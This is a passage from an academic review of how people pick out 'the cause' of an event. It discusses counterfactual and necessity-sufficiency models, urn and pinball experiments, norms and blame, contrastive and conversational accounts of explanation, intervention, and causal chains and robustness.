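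Woodward would still like to know why these particular weights work. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier defined the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient, which combines the same two ideas with different weights. For two independent factors, C and A, Pearl's quantity for C is Pr(A) in a conjunctive structure and 1 − Pr(A) in a disjunctive one. Neither value depends on how often C occurs, so Pearl's quantity cannot explain why people's ratings of an event change when only that event becomes rarer.

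The measure of Icard and colleagues has the opposite gap. In a disjunctive structure, where either C or A is enough to produce the effect, the measure equals Pr(C), so the frequency of A should not affect how people rate C. But Quillien and Lucas's *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* reviews experiments in which people rated one of two sufficient events higher when the other was unlikely.

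### Four games of chance

Most earlier experiments used two causes and simple structures, for which the rival models make similar predictions. Quillien and Lucas designed games in which the models' predictions would differ more. In the first three games, players draw one ball from each of several urns. Participants played ten rounds, then watched a fictitious player win. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because of the colored ball from a particular urn.

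The first game has four urns and requires three colored balls to win. In two urns, one ball in ten is colored, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The fictitious player drew four colored balls, so no single draw was necessary, and the necessity-sufficiency measure therefore favors the likely draws. The 37 participants instead rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 on average compared with 5.35 for the likely ones. The sample was small, but the difference was clear (p < .001).

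The second game has three urns and requires two colored balls. One group saw the player draw three colored balls. Another saw him draw a black ball from the most promising urn and win with the other two. These are the average ratings for participants who passed a check on their grasp of the odds, almost 200 in each group:

| Chance of a colored ball | Three colored balls drawn | Black ball from the 95% urn |
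|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.52 | **7.65** |
| 50% | **6.52** | 6.36 |
| 95% | 5.12 | – |

When all three draws produced a colored ball, people favored the draw from the 50% urn as the cause. They would not have chosen it if they always named the rarest event or always named the most common one. Usually the 95% urn yields a colored ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the outcome depends on the 50% urn. But if the 95% urn doesn't yield one, the player needs colored balls from both of the others, and the 5% urn becomes the main obstacle. Both groups had the same rules and practice rounds, so people must have considered what actually happened as well as the general odds.

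When all three draws succeeded, the necessity-sufficiency measure ranked the 95% urn first, while people ranked it last. Its predictions correlated with the five average ratings at .67, compared with .99 for the Counterfactual Effect Size model. Correlations based on five data points are imprecise, but the wrong ranking still counts against the measure.

In the third game, the necessity-sufficiency measure matched people's average ratings better than its rival did. A player needs one orange ball and one purple ball to win. The only orange urn gives an orange ball 95% of the time. One purple urn gives a purple ball 90% of the time, and the other does so 5% of the time. When all three draws succeeded, people rated the orange ball 7.44, the likely purple ball 6.17 and the unlikely purple ball 4.11. When the likely purple urn gave a black ball instead, the unlikely purple ball's rating rose to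 7.57, above the orange ball's 6.95. The necessity-sufficiency measure's correlation with these averages was .98, compared with .80 for its rival, but the two measures fitted individual answers almost equally well.

Woodward thinks the results of the second game can be explained without an elaborate model of imagined alternatives. He suggests that people first pick the most probable combination of draws that was enough to win, then pick the less probable draw within it. This matches the ratings in both cases. When all three balls are colored, the most probable winning pair is the 50% and 95% draws, so people would pick the 50% draw. When the ball from the 95% urn is black, the only winning pair is the 5% and 50% draws, so they would pick the 5% draw.

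But this procedure gives the wrong answer in the third game, which Woodward does not discuss. With three colored balls, the most probable winning pair is the orange ball and the likely purple ball. The purple ball is slightly less probable than the orange one, so the procedure predicts that people will choose it, but they clearly preferred the orange ball. They seem to have noticed that the player had a spare purple ball but no spare orange one.

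The fourth game resembles pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball to one of two lower flippers, and the player wins if that lower flipper sends it into a bucket. The 357 participants rated how far the top flipper's direction had caused a win. Their average rating was 7.11 when the lower flipper the ball didn't reach pointed away from its bucket, and 4.95 when that flipper pointed towards its bucket. In the second case, the player would have won whichever way the top flipper pointed.

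In this game, whether the win depended on the top flipper affected the scores far more than whether that flipper's direction was unusual. When the unreached flipper pointed away, an unlikely top-flipper direction scored 7.24 and a likely one 6.98. When the unreached flipper pointed towards the bucket, the two scores were practically identical, although the necessity-sufficiency measure predicted a preference for the likely direction.

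### Balls that miss the gate and air that is always there

In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) used animations with no people in them. Two balls, A and B, roll towards a stationary ball, E, but each has to get past its own blocker, which sometimes stops it. In the conjunctive version, E goes through a gate only if both balls hit it. In the disjunctive version, one hit is enough. After seeing how often each blocker let its ball through, participants chose whether a sentence naming ball A or one naming ball B better described what had happened.

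When both balls got through, people in the conjunctive version overwhelmingly named the ball that was usually blocked, and people in the disjunctive version named the ball that usually got through. The measure predicts both choices. But it makes the wrong prediction for the conjunctive version when both balls are blocked and E stays where it is. Either block was enough to keep E from going through the gate, so the causal structure of that outcome is disjunctive, and the measure predicts that people will name the more usual block. They named each block half the time.

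The probabilities and the causal structure are the same whether two balls each suffice for a success or two blocks each suffice for a failure. Since people responded so differently to the two cases, something else must have affected their responses. It might be that the outcome failed to occur, or that the animation as a whole was still conjunctive.

Conditions that are always present raise a different problem. Woodward reports that Cheng and Novick (1991) found that people do not consider such a condition a cause at all, and that they distinguish it from one that is merely usual. This is why Woodward uses dry leaves in his examples instead of the traditional oxygen. If C is always present, Pr(C) is 1 and the conjunctive formula reduces to Pr(A). Oxygen would then score only .1 where flames are rare, but .9 in a kitchen where a flame burns 90% of the time. If people deny that oxygen causes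 fires, they should deny it in the kitchen too. The Counterfactual Effect Size model handles this case better, because something that never varies cannot account for any of the variation in the outcome.

### The likelier culprit

Woodward describes a rival account by Patricia Cheng, which she had not yet published. If a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, a doctor with no further information should suspect the more common one. If people treat the office lights as the same kind of puzzle, they will credit the colleague who is usually there, because they are asking which factor most probably produced the effect. Ranking the factors by Pr(C) is correct for that question.

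This doesn't work directly for the match and the leaves, since neither could have started the fire alone. Cheng suggests that people instead ask why there might have been no fire. Either a missing match or missing leaves would explain that, but the match is missing 90% of the time and the leaves only 10%, so a missing match is the more likely reason. On this account, people therefore name the match as the cause when there is a fire.

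The account is attractive because it explains both preferences by a sensible form of inference. But people already know that both factors were present, so it is odd that they would need to infer which one was probably responsible. Woodward admits this is puzzling, but replies that people may be treating the case as a guide to similar cases.

The result with the blocked balls is a more serious objection. To explain why people prefer the match, Cheng has to assume that they silently ask which factor's absence would most probably have prevented the effect, and that they choose the factor that is absent most often. When both balls were blocked, the experimenters directly asked participants almost the same question, and the participants showed no preference. Perhaps people reason differently when they only imagine the failure, but Cheng's account would have to explain why.

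### Whether blame explains the effect of rules

Many people might blame Professor Smith for taking a pen, whereas nobody blames a rolling ball. There are three main explanations of why his taking a pen seems to matter more than the assistant's taking one.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) hold that rules influence the causal judgment itself. Breaking a rule is abnormal, so people readily imagine Smith leaving the pen where it was, which makes his act seem more of a cause. In Alicke's account, as Reuter and colleagues describe it, people disapprove of what Smith did, want to blame him for the receptionist's problem, and exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. Samland and Waldmann instead think that the rule changes how people understand the question. "Who caused the problem?" can mean "Who is accountable for it?", and someone who takes it that way can name Smith while believing that both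 people who took pens contributed equally.

Reuter and colleagues tested a rule that had nothing to do with the outcome. In this version of the login story, only Alice may log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. One morning both log in at the same moment, and the computer sends its empty email. Most participants named both women as the cause when there was no rule, but with the rule, 80.4% named Zoe alone and 12.0% named both.

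The rule had a very large effect, but all three explanations can account for it. Zoe's login was abnormal, and participants also blamed her for it, rating her −2.00 on average on a scale from −3 (very blameworthy) to 3 (very praiseworthy). Reuter and colleagues add that people may simply have inferred that Zoe seldom logged in during the morning, which would make this an effect of frequency. Unlike the pen story, which states what professors usually do, the login story leaves room for that inference.

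In another version with no rule, the simultaneous logins had a worse outcome, deleting emails that contained important customer information. The share of participants who named both women fell from 81.5% to 48.6%, and the share who named neither rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. If people exaggerated causal roles to justify blame, a bad outcome should have made them more willing to name someone. Blame ratings were also no higher than when the computer sent only an empty email. Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation does not predict the change either, because the badness of the outcome plays no role in it.

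Reuter and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to hold someone responsible for harm she neither intended nor could have foreseen. If so, many participants took "who caused" to mean roughly "who is responsible", much as Samland and Waldmann claim. But the experimenters did not ask about responsibility, so this is a conjecture.

The best evidence against the blame explanation comes from disjunctive cases, in which either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome. The rule-breaker has still broken the rule, so anyone inclined to blame him has the same reason to exaggerate his role. But Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, cite several experiments in which people favored the *permissible* act as the cause. A defender of the blame explanation could answer that we blame people less for harm that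 would have happened anyway. That might lower the rule-breaker's rating, but it does not explain why he ranks below someone who did nothing wrong. The finding is equally hard to explain if people take the causal question to be about accountability.

Henne and colleagues found the same reversal in cases where nobody did anything wrong. In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat starts when he turns the key if the motor is in the lock position. Either he moves the motor into that position, or he finds it there and leaves it alone. Across three such stories with 806 participants, people agreed more that the outcome happened because of an action (6.25 out of 7) than because of an inaction (5.75). When the experimenters added another factor that would have been enough by itself to produce the outcome, people rated inactions as more causal than actions.

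If actions seemed more causal because they transmit some kind of force, the preference should not have reversed. Henne and colleagues explain the preference by the fact that people can more easily imagine someone not acting than an idle person doing something. The necessity-sufficiency measure then treats inaction like a normal event and action like an abnormal one.

The experiment with colliding balls shows that people's expectations can affect causal judgments even when nobody can be held accountable. It does not show that moral rules work in the same way, because the animations varied only how often each ball got through. Gill and colleagues come closer to connecting the two, because they found the same interaction for moral norms and norms of proper functioning. A broken machine violates a norm of proper functioning, but few people would morally condemn it.

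*Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports that norms also influence what people expect to cause outcomes that have not yet happened. This is hard to explain if people are justifying blame for harm already done. It is less of a problem for Samland and Waldmann's account, because people can ask in advance who will be accountable if something goes wrong.

People are also more likely to say that someone caused an outcome if he intended it or knew it would follow. This seems to support explanations based on blame or accountability, but Quillien and Lucas offer a causal one. Suppose a boy kicks a ball and breaks a vase. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim had the vase stood a little to the left, and it would still have broken. If it was an accident, it would not have broken had it stood there. The kick and the breakage therefore go together more reliably when the boy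 intended the result. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, because the boy who meant to break the vase is also more to blame.

Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. Reuter and colleagues asked "who caused" the outcome because they thought asking *how much* each person contributed would be ambiguous. Samland and Waldmann object that "who caused" is ambiguous too. In earlier work, Cheng asked the much narrower question of how probable a factor would make the effect if no other cause were present. Woodward points out that the answer to this question should not depend on how often the factor occurs. A poison is just as deadly if people seldom drink it. Someone could give the same answer to Cheng's question for the professor's pen and the assistant's, and still name the professor when asked who caused the problem.

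## How the question, the listener and the means of control narrow the choice

Two people can agree on every fact about an event and still name different causes, because they want to know different things. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, takes an example from Hart and Honoré. During a famine in India, a peasant may name the drought as the cause, while a World Health Organization official may name the government's failure to store enough food.

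### What the event is compared with

The peasant is comparing this year with years when the rains came, while the official is comparing India with other countries. A "why" question contrasts what happened with an alternative, called its *foil*, which speakers often leave unspoken or mark only by stress. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did Adam, rather than someone else, eat it?" or "Why did he eat the apple, rather than something else?"

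Gijsbers writes in *Explanation and determination* (2011) that most or all explanations are now commonly accepted to involve contrasts. Philosophers disagree about how the contrast works. David Lewis proposed that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have caused the second. For example, he explained that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford.

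Lipton's remedy is to require that the explanation cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The Monash invitation meets this requirement only if Oxford did not send one. Lipton points out that this resembles Mill's method of difference, which finds causes by comparing two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one. Hilton's *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (1988) had included a chapter by Germund Hesslow on "the problem of causal selection". Cheng and Novick (1991) count Hesslow among those who compare the event with a contrasting causal background.

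A comparison of this kind rules out many background conditions at once. Cheng and Novick (1992) remark that investigators of a plane crash are unlikely to say that gravity caused it, because gravity acted equally on the planes that landed safely. In the factory that keeps oxygen away from a delicate process, however, the presence of oxygen distinguishes the day of the fire from other days.

Lipton admits that an event and its foil usually differ in several ways, and his account does not select among these differences. Broadbent (2007), in *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, sees a more basic problem, which is that the account predicts nothing until someone supplies a foil. An arsonist's act is the difference between a burning warehouse and an intact one, but the builder's work is the difference between a burning warehouse and an empty plot. Lipton replied that a theory of explanation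 need not say why people find one contrast more interesting than another. Broadbent accepts this for explanation but not for law, because we imprison the arsonist and may hire the builder again, and we cannot choose which of them committed a crime.

Norms could supply the missing foil. A court can compare what happened with what would have happened had everyone obeyed the law. The builder broke no law, so this comparison doesn't pick out the builder's action as the cause. But then the norm largely determines which condition is selected, and the contrast adds little to the account of abnormality.

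### What the listener already knows

A speaker can also leave out a condition because the listener will understand it anyway, as Mill allowed. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued in 1986 that people pick out the condition that is abnormal given the background knowledge they take for granted. In 1990 Hilton treated causal explanation more generally as a form of conversation, in which speakers who are trying to be helpful say only what the listener needs. Schweder similarly argues in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection* (1999) that the choice depends on what both the person asking and the person explaining presuppose.

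In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob sees that Alice has a tan and asks why. She says, "I was just in Rome." He can work out that it was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. Her answer would be poor if he already knew about the trip, or if he knew that it had rained in Rome all week.

A good explanation can, however, repeat a cause the listener already knows. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether to apologize for that too. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time for only a few words. The answer "Because you were late" names a cause Bob already knew, but it helps him because he can infer that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered.

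### Which condition someone can change

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that in practical matters a cause is a condition that we can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent the effect. So the same event can have different causes for different people. When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the cause is taking the bend too fast for the driver, the road surface for the county surveyor, and the design of the car for the manufacturer.

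The current version of this idea is that people name the best place to intervene. Woodward explains it with the match and the dry leaves, both of which the fire needed. Someone who wants to start another fire should supply a match, since leaves are probably there already, and someone who wants to prevent one can remove either. The match is therefore the better target for starting fires and no worse for preventing them. The same reasoning favors the more common condition when either of two is enough, as with two fatal diseases. Someone who wanted to cause a death could use either disease, but preventing the common one saves more lives. We would therefore expect people to name the common disease as the cause.

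The necessity-sufficiency measure predicts these same choices, and Woodward thinks the idea of intervention may explain why the measure works. The idea also covers rules, because the natural way to keep pens on the receptionist's desk is to make the professors obey the rule. The two accounts differ when something besides frequency, such as difficulty, affects which intervention is best. Lightning is rare, so it scores highly on the measure, but nobody can easily produce or prevent it. Woodward suggests testing whether difficulty affects selection separately from rarity.

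They also differ when one condition can combine with many others. In Woodward's example, malnutrition does not kill alone but can kill in combination with any of many infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people are malnourished, that each of five infections independently infects 10% of people, and that death requires malnutrition and at least one infection. About 12.3% of people die. Ending malnutrition would prevent all these deaths, but eliminating one infection would only reduce deaths to 10.3%, because the other four would still kill. Yet for a person who died malnourished with a single infection, the necessity-sufficiency measure gives the infection about .9 and malnutrition about .8.

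Woodward expects that a coroner would write down the infection, whereas some public health researchers would name malnutrition. He knows of no experiment on what people in general would say. He argues that malnutrition is the better choice, so the intervention account can be used to correct ordinary practice as well as describe it. But that advice depends on costs. If there were a cheap vaccine for the one infection that caused most of the deaths, it might be better to target the infection.

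When both balls were blocked in Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, people named each block half the time, which neither account predicts. If people wanted to prevent that outcome, they should have named the more usual block. Woodward notes that indifference would make sense if they wanted to bring the outcome about again, since either block would do. But then they should also have been indifferent when either ball was enough to send the third through the gate, and they chose the usual ball in that case. The account works only if people had different aims in the two cases, and it does not predict which aim they will have.

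### One fire and four people asking

Suppose a tumble dryer sets fire to a house. Lint had been collecting inside the machine for two years. One evening the thermostat stuck, so the heat stayed on and the lint caught fire. The flames spread to flammable wall panels, which building rules allow, and the house burned down. It would still be standing if the dryer had been off, if the thermostat had worked, if there had been no lint, or if the panels had not been there.

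| Who asks | Foil | Difference from the foil | Already known | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | Other evenings when the dryer ran | Stuck thermostat | The dryer was on | Lint |
| Insurer | Another customer's thermostat stuck, but no fire started | Lint | The thermostat stuck | Lint, by requiring customers to clean it out |
| Engineer | Dryers just as full of lint switched themselves off | Stuck thermostat | Lint burns | Thermostat |
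| Fire-safety legislator | Other dryer fires never left the laundry room | Wall panels | Dryers sometimes catch fire | Wall panels |

Three of the four can change the thing that differs from the foil, but the householder can't. The stuck thermostat explains why the fire broke out that evening, but she could not have known that it would stick. She can, however, clean the lint out of her next dryer. Whether she should be told about the thermostat or the lint depends on whether she wants to understand why the fire happened that evening or prevent another one.

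These answers can all be true, because each gives one necessary condition without ruling out the others, but that doesn't settle who should pay. They would conflict if someone claimed to have found the *only* cause, or if the insurer denied that a working thermostat would have saved the house.

Harding and colleagues make the same point about an older example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a physician, a barrister, a carriage-builder and a civic planner each explain a death on the road. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that what counts as relevant to an explanation changes with the context. Harding and colleagues answer that all four speakers cite parts of one causal structure, and that which part is worth mentioning depends on the listener's needs. The speaker's profession is only a clue to those needs. For example, if a court asks a physician who saw the crash whether the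 driver was distracted, the physician should not describe the victim's injuries.

### Choosing the words that help most

Harding and colleagues combine the listener's knowledge and power to act in one formal account. "The house burned because of the thatch" is true in this account whenever the thatch was a cause at all, so the speaker selects the cause, not the meaning of "because". She considers how each true sentence would change the listener's beliefs, what he would then do, and how well that would turn out for him. She subtracts the effort of producing and understanding the sentence, which is one reason not to list every condition. The listener can in turn reason about why she chose that sentence, as Bob did about Charlie.

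In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not how fires start. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Alice knows that a fire needs both. Whether she names the thatch or the drought as the cause, she rules out one of Bob's possibilities, so the two statements are equally informative. But Bob's own roof is thatched and he is deciding whether to replace it, so the statement about thatch is more useful to him.

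The pay-offs that Harding and colleagues chose weaken the example a little. Replacing the roof is worth 0, and keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. Bob should value keeping the roof at −1 after hearing about the thatch and at −1/3 after hearing about the drought. If he always chose the option with the higher value, he would replace the roof either way. Naming the thatch helps only because the model allows for listeners who sometimes pick the worse option, and do so less often when it is much worse.

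Usually the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, so Harding and colleagues use a *manipulation game* to represent a general interest in control. The listener chooses one factor to change, and scores a point in each way things might have been where changing that factor would change whether the fire happens. The points are weighted by how probable each of those possibilities is.

Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 70% of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so it scores .70. Changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, so it scores .10. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, and changing the weather makes a difference only to houses without thatch.

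| Factor the listener changes | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch (rare) | **.70** | .30 |
| Drought (common) | .10 | **.90** |

Bob can't work out these scores because he doesn't know the real structure. If Alice names the thatch, he rules out the structure in which only drought matters. Across the other three, changing the thatch scores 2/3 on average and changing the drought scores 1/3, whatever the probabilities of drought and thatch. He will therefore act on whichever factor she names. Alice, who knows the structure, should name the rare factor if the fire needs both and the common one if either is enough, which is the pattern experimenters find.

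In the game, malnutrition is also a better choice than the single infection. With the numbers used above, changing whether someone is malnourished affects survival in 41% of cases, compared with about 20% for changing one infection. This matches Woodward's advice, and a coroner who names the infection must have a narrower purpose than general control.

The scores in the table match those Pearl's measure gives for two independent factors, so the game has the same weakness. It can explain why people choose the rarer of two causes, but not why their rating of an event changes when only that event becomes rarer.

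### Why the last event is still a puzzle

In the basic login story, many people named the later woman although the email needed both logins. Comparing that day with an ordinary day does not favor her, because either woman's absence would have prevented the email. She is favored if people silently use a different foil and ask why the computer sent the email at that moment rather than a minute earlier, because only the later login makes that difference. Broadbent's objection applies here, since participants were asked who caused the email, which does not specify such a foil. Experimenters could specify one by asking why the email went out today rather than yesterday, when only Zoe had logged in. The difference would then be Alice's login, even if she had logged in before Zoe today. If people still preferred the later woman, they could not be choosing by contrast alone.

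The listener's knowledge helps even less, because participants had read about both logins. Perhaps people treat the first event as already known by the time the second occurs. That would fit Spellman's finding that the order in which people learn about events affects how much causal credit each one gets. It does not fit Segura and McCloy's finding that people imagined the second player's move going differently even when the story mentioned him first, although those participants were asked how the outcome could have been undone rather than what caused it.

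The intervention account doesn't distinguish between the two women, because it concerns control on future occasions, and a manager who wanted no more empty emails could keep either of them off the computer. Control at the time seems more promising, since only the second woman could still have prevented the email once the first had logged in. But in the coin game neither man can control how his coin lands. What people *think* a player could have controlled may still affect blame, as McCoy and colleagues suggest.

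In the manipulation game, two equally likely events get equal scores whatever their order. Harding and colleagues note that the game becomes the Counterfactual Effect Size model if it draws its alternatives from versions close to what happened. That model, as Quillien uses it, also adjusts for how much each event varies. Late events could then count as easier to change. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the early event happened in 95% of the imagined versions and the late one in 60%. If the outcome needs both events, changing the late one scores .95 and changing the early one .60. If either is enough, changing the late one scores .05 and changing the early one .40. The game now reproduces both the preference for late events and its reversal.

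But those percentages describe how people imagine the past, and the listener's needs do not explain them, because in the next round of the coin game the first toss will be as open as the second. Perhaps people who have to act usually arrive partway through, when the early conditions are already in place and only the later ones can still change. Naming the last event would then be a useful habit in general, even in cases where it does not help. The experiments described so far do not test this guess.

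Van Fraassen proposed a standard that favors later events. He prefers an explanation that *screens off* its rival, meaning that once we know it, learning the rival no longer changes the probability of what happened. The fall from a ladder screens off the slip if the slip could kill only through the fall. Cooper's tails does not screen off Jones's heads, because the chance that they lost stays at one half until we know both results. The standard therefore applies to successive steps in a chain rather than to two separate contributions. Harding and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which people preferred the earlier steps.

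## Which step in a chain gets named

The fall from the ladder screens off the slip, which is a good reason to name the fall as the cause. But someone who asks why the man fell wants to hear about the slip. An explanation has to stop somewhere along the causal chain, and the best place depends partly on the question.

### Bacon, an alarm and the neighbors

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, work through a chain with three steps. Cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector, and the alarm annoys the neighbors. Someone cooks bacon on half of all days. Bacon sets off the alarm two times in three, and on 20% of days something else, such as a roommate's cigarette, would set it off anyway. The alarm annoys the neighbors two times in three, and on 20% of days something else would annoy them. Over 450 days, we should expect the neighbors to be annoyed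 this often:

| | Alarm went off | Alarm stayed silent | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bacon** | 121 of 165 days (73%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 133 of 225 (59%) |
| **No bacon** | 33 of 45 days (73%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 69 of 225 (31%) |

Bacon nearly doubles the chance that the neighbors are annoyed, from 31% to 59%. But the alarm screens off the bacon, meaning that once we know whether the alarm went off, the bacon makes no difference to the prediction.

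This works only because the bacon affects the neighbors entirely through the alarm. If the smell of frying also drifted through their window and bothered them, bacon days would be worse for them even when the alarm stayed silent.

The alarm's advantage also depends on the links being unreliable. If bacon always set off the alarm and nothing else did, the two would occur on the same days and predict the neighbors' mood equally well. The Counterfactual Effect Size model measures causal strength by correlation. If imagined alternatives follow only the general odds, the bacon's correlation with the alarm and the alarm's correlation with the annoyance are both .535. The bacon's correlation with the annoyance is the product of the two, .286. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the model can never rate the earlier step above the later one in a chain like this. With a stability of .5, the scores rise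 to .585 for the alarm and .329 for the bacon, but their order stays the same.

People seem to give earlier steps more credit than that. Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students that, in mice, hormone A usually causes hormone B, and either B or hormone C can cause hormone D. When a mouse had all four hormones, the students agreed that D was present because of A more strongly than the models predicted. This was one of a few clear misses, and the models otherwise reproduced the average ratings well. The result fits a more general finding that people often treat the first step in a chain as informative even when they already know whether the middle step occurred.

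Suppose a neighbor asks why the alarm went off. The alarm is now the effect, so it can't also be the cause. Cooking bacon raises the probability of the alarm from 20% to 73%, and someone is cooking bacon on 79% of the days when the alarm sounds (165 out of 210). The bacon is therefore the better answer, although the chain and all its probabilities are the same as before. Screening off ranks the steps only relative to a chosen effect. A neighbor who has listened to the alarm for ten minutes probably wants to know why it went off, even if he asks, "Why do I have to put up with this?"

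### Tracing a chain back to what someone did

Every step has a cause of its own, so a neighbor could go on to ask why anyone was cooking bacon. Hart and Honoré thought that when people trace an event back to a deliberate human act, they usually stop there rather than ask what led the person to act.

Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that participants tended to prefer the more recent cause in chains of physical events, but chose the earlier cause when it was a human action. Suppose burning grass sets fire to a forest. We would expect people to name the burning grass as the cause if sunlight through a broken bottle lit it, but to name the person's act if someone lit it.

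This difference is hard to explain by probability alone. Once the grass is burning, the forest is in the same danger whether a match or sunlight lit it. The burning grass screens off both equally, so someone who only wanted to predict the forest fire would have no more reason to ask about one than the other.

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, had already tested whether probability or controllability better explains which causes people prefer. In four experiments, participants read about chains of events that ended badly, such as in a forest fire. They judged how well each cause explained the outcome, how much it changed the outcome's probability, and how far society could control it. They rated voluntary acts as better explanations than physical causes. Measures of probability change generally did not predict this preference,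 but perceived controllability accounted for it statistically. This fits the view that people name the best place to intervene, since a law can deter people from starting fires but cannot stop sunlight from starting them.

Probability mattered more in the later experiments. Hilton and colleagues distinguished a cause's *sufficiency*, the probability of the outcome when the cause occurs, from its *covariation* with the outcome, which is that probability minus the probability of the outcome without the cause. In the kitchen example, the sufficiency of bacon for annoyed neighbors is 59%, and its covariation is 59% minus 31%, or 28 percentage points. Participants' preferences followed judgments of sufficiency more closely than judgments of covariation. Perceived sufficiency also explained some, but not all, of their preference for voluntary acts over physical causes.

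Neither result shows that controllability or sufficiency *produces* the preference. People may judge arson to be more controllable, or more certain to end in a fire, because they have already chosen the arsonist as the cause. A better test would vary only how controllable the act is, for example by comparing an arsonist whom nothing could have stopped with one whom a fence would have kept out.

These experiments are also better evidence that people trace events back *to* deliberate acts than that they stop there. To show that people stop, an experiment needs a chain in which something before the act is also a good candidate for the cause. *The texture of causal construals* (Strickland, Silver and Keil, 2016) offers one reason why people might stop. Participants estimated that psychological events have fewer causes than physical events do, and were less inclined to think of those causes as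 a linear chain. If a decision seems to have few causes, people may see little reason to look further back. But they don't always treat a decision as the beginning. They hold someone less responsible when another person manipulated him into acting, especially if the manipulation bypassed his own beliefs and wishes. An arsonist under someone else's control is then more like an intermediate step, such as the burning grass, than the start of the chain.

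### When the details in between could have differed

An arsonist also differs from a patch of sunlight in that he strikes a second match if the first goes out. The fire depends on him but hardly at all on which match he used, whereas a passing cloud could have stopped the sunlight from starting a fire.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal relationship *insensitive* to the extent that it would continue to hold if the circumstances had been different. Later work, including his own, often uses the word *robust*. To say that one event caused another normally implies two counterfactuals:

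- if the cause occurs, the effect occurs;
- if the cause does not occur, the effect does not occur.

Most discussions of causes as difference-makers concentrate on whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Woodward argues that we care more about how robust the link from cause to effect is, meaning whether the cause would have had the same effect on another day, in different weather, or with slightly different people present.

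He takes an example from David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one person a job, so the person who would otherwise have had it takes a job elsewhere and displaces someone else in turn. These people marry different partners than they otherwise would have, and have children who eventually die. Each of those deaths depended on Lewis's letter, because the children would not have existed without it, yet it would be bizarre to say that the letter killed anyone. Many small changes in circumstances would have led to different marriages and different children. By contrast, when someone is shot at point-blank range, only something remarkable would save them.

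The length of the chain is not why the letter fails. Woodward points out that the shooting can also be divided into as many steps as we like. The bullet damages the heart, the heart stops pumping, and oxygen no longer reaches the brain. Listing these steps makes the chain longer without making the death any less certain. A short chain can also be fragile. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. Her scratch caused the breakage in only two steps, but it would not have done so without the promise.

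A distant cause can also be robust. One of Woodward's examples is a weakened immune system, which, like malnutrition, can kill in combination with any of many infections. Suppose twenty infections are circulating, and a healthy person fights off all of them. In a weakened patient, each has an independent 10% chance of taking hold during the year, and any that does is fatal. The patient's chance of dying that year is then 1 − .9²⁰, or about 88%.

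Suppose he dies of the seventh infection. Once we know that this infection took hold, knowing the state of his immune system doesn't help us predict his death, so by the standard of screening off we should name the infection. But if a vaccine had protected him against that infection from the start of the year, his chance of dying would still have been 1 − .9¹⁹, or about 86%. With a healthy immune system, it would have been zero. The infection explains how he died, but we need to mention his immune system to explain why he was likely to die of something.

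His doctors still had reason to treat the infection. If it was the only one he caught, a drug that cured it would have saved him, at least for the time being. The 86% applies to a patient at the start of the year, who might still catch any of the other infections.

Robustness also depends on how we describe the effect. Woodward observes that a claim about exactly how a bottle shattered is more sensitive than a claim that it shattered. Similarly, the weak immune system is a robust cause of the patient's death, but not of his death *from the seventh infection*, which had only a 10% chance of taking hold. To explain why he died of that infection rather than another, we need to say how he was exposed to it.

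There is some evidence that people value robustness. Woodward cites experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues (2018) to support his claim that people regard robust relationships as especially good examples of causation. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) proposes an "exportable dependence theory", which holds that people look for dependencies they can apply to other situations. Her experiments separated dependence from physical contact. In double prevention, an outcome can depend on someone who has no physical contact with it, as the parcel's arrival depended on Clara although she never touched it. When people thought about events in terms of goals or functions, they based their causal judgments on dependence and gave relatively little weight to physical connections. When they thought about mechanisms, both dependence and physical connections affected their judgments.

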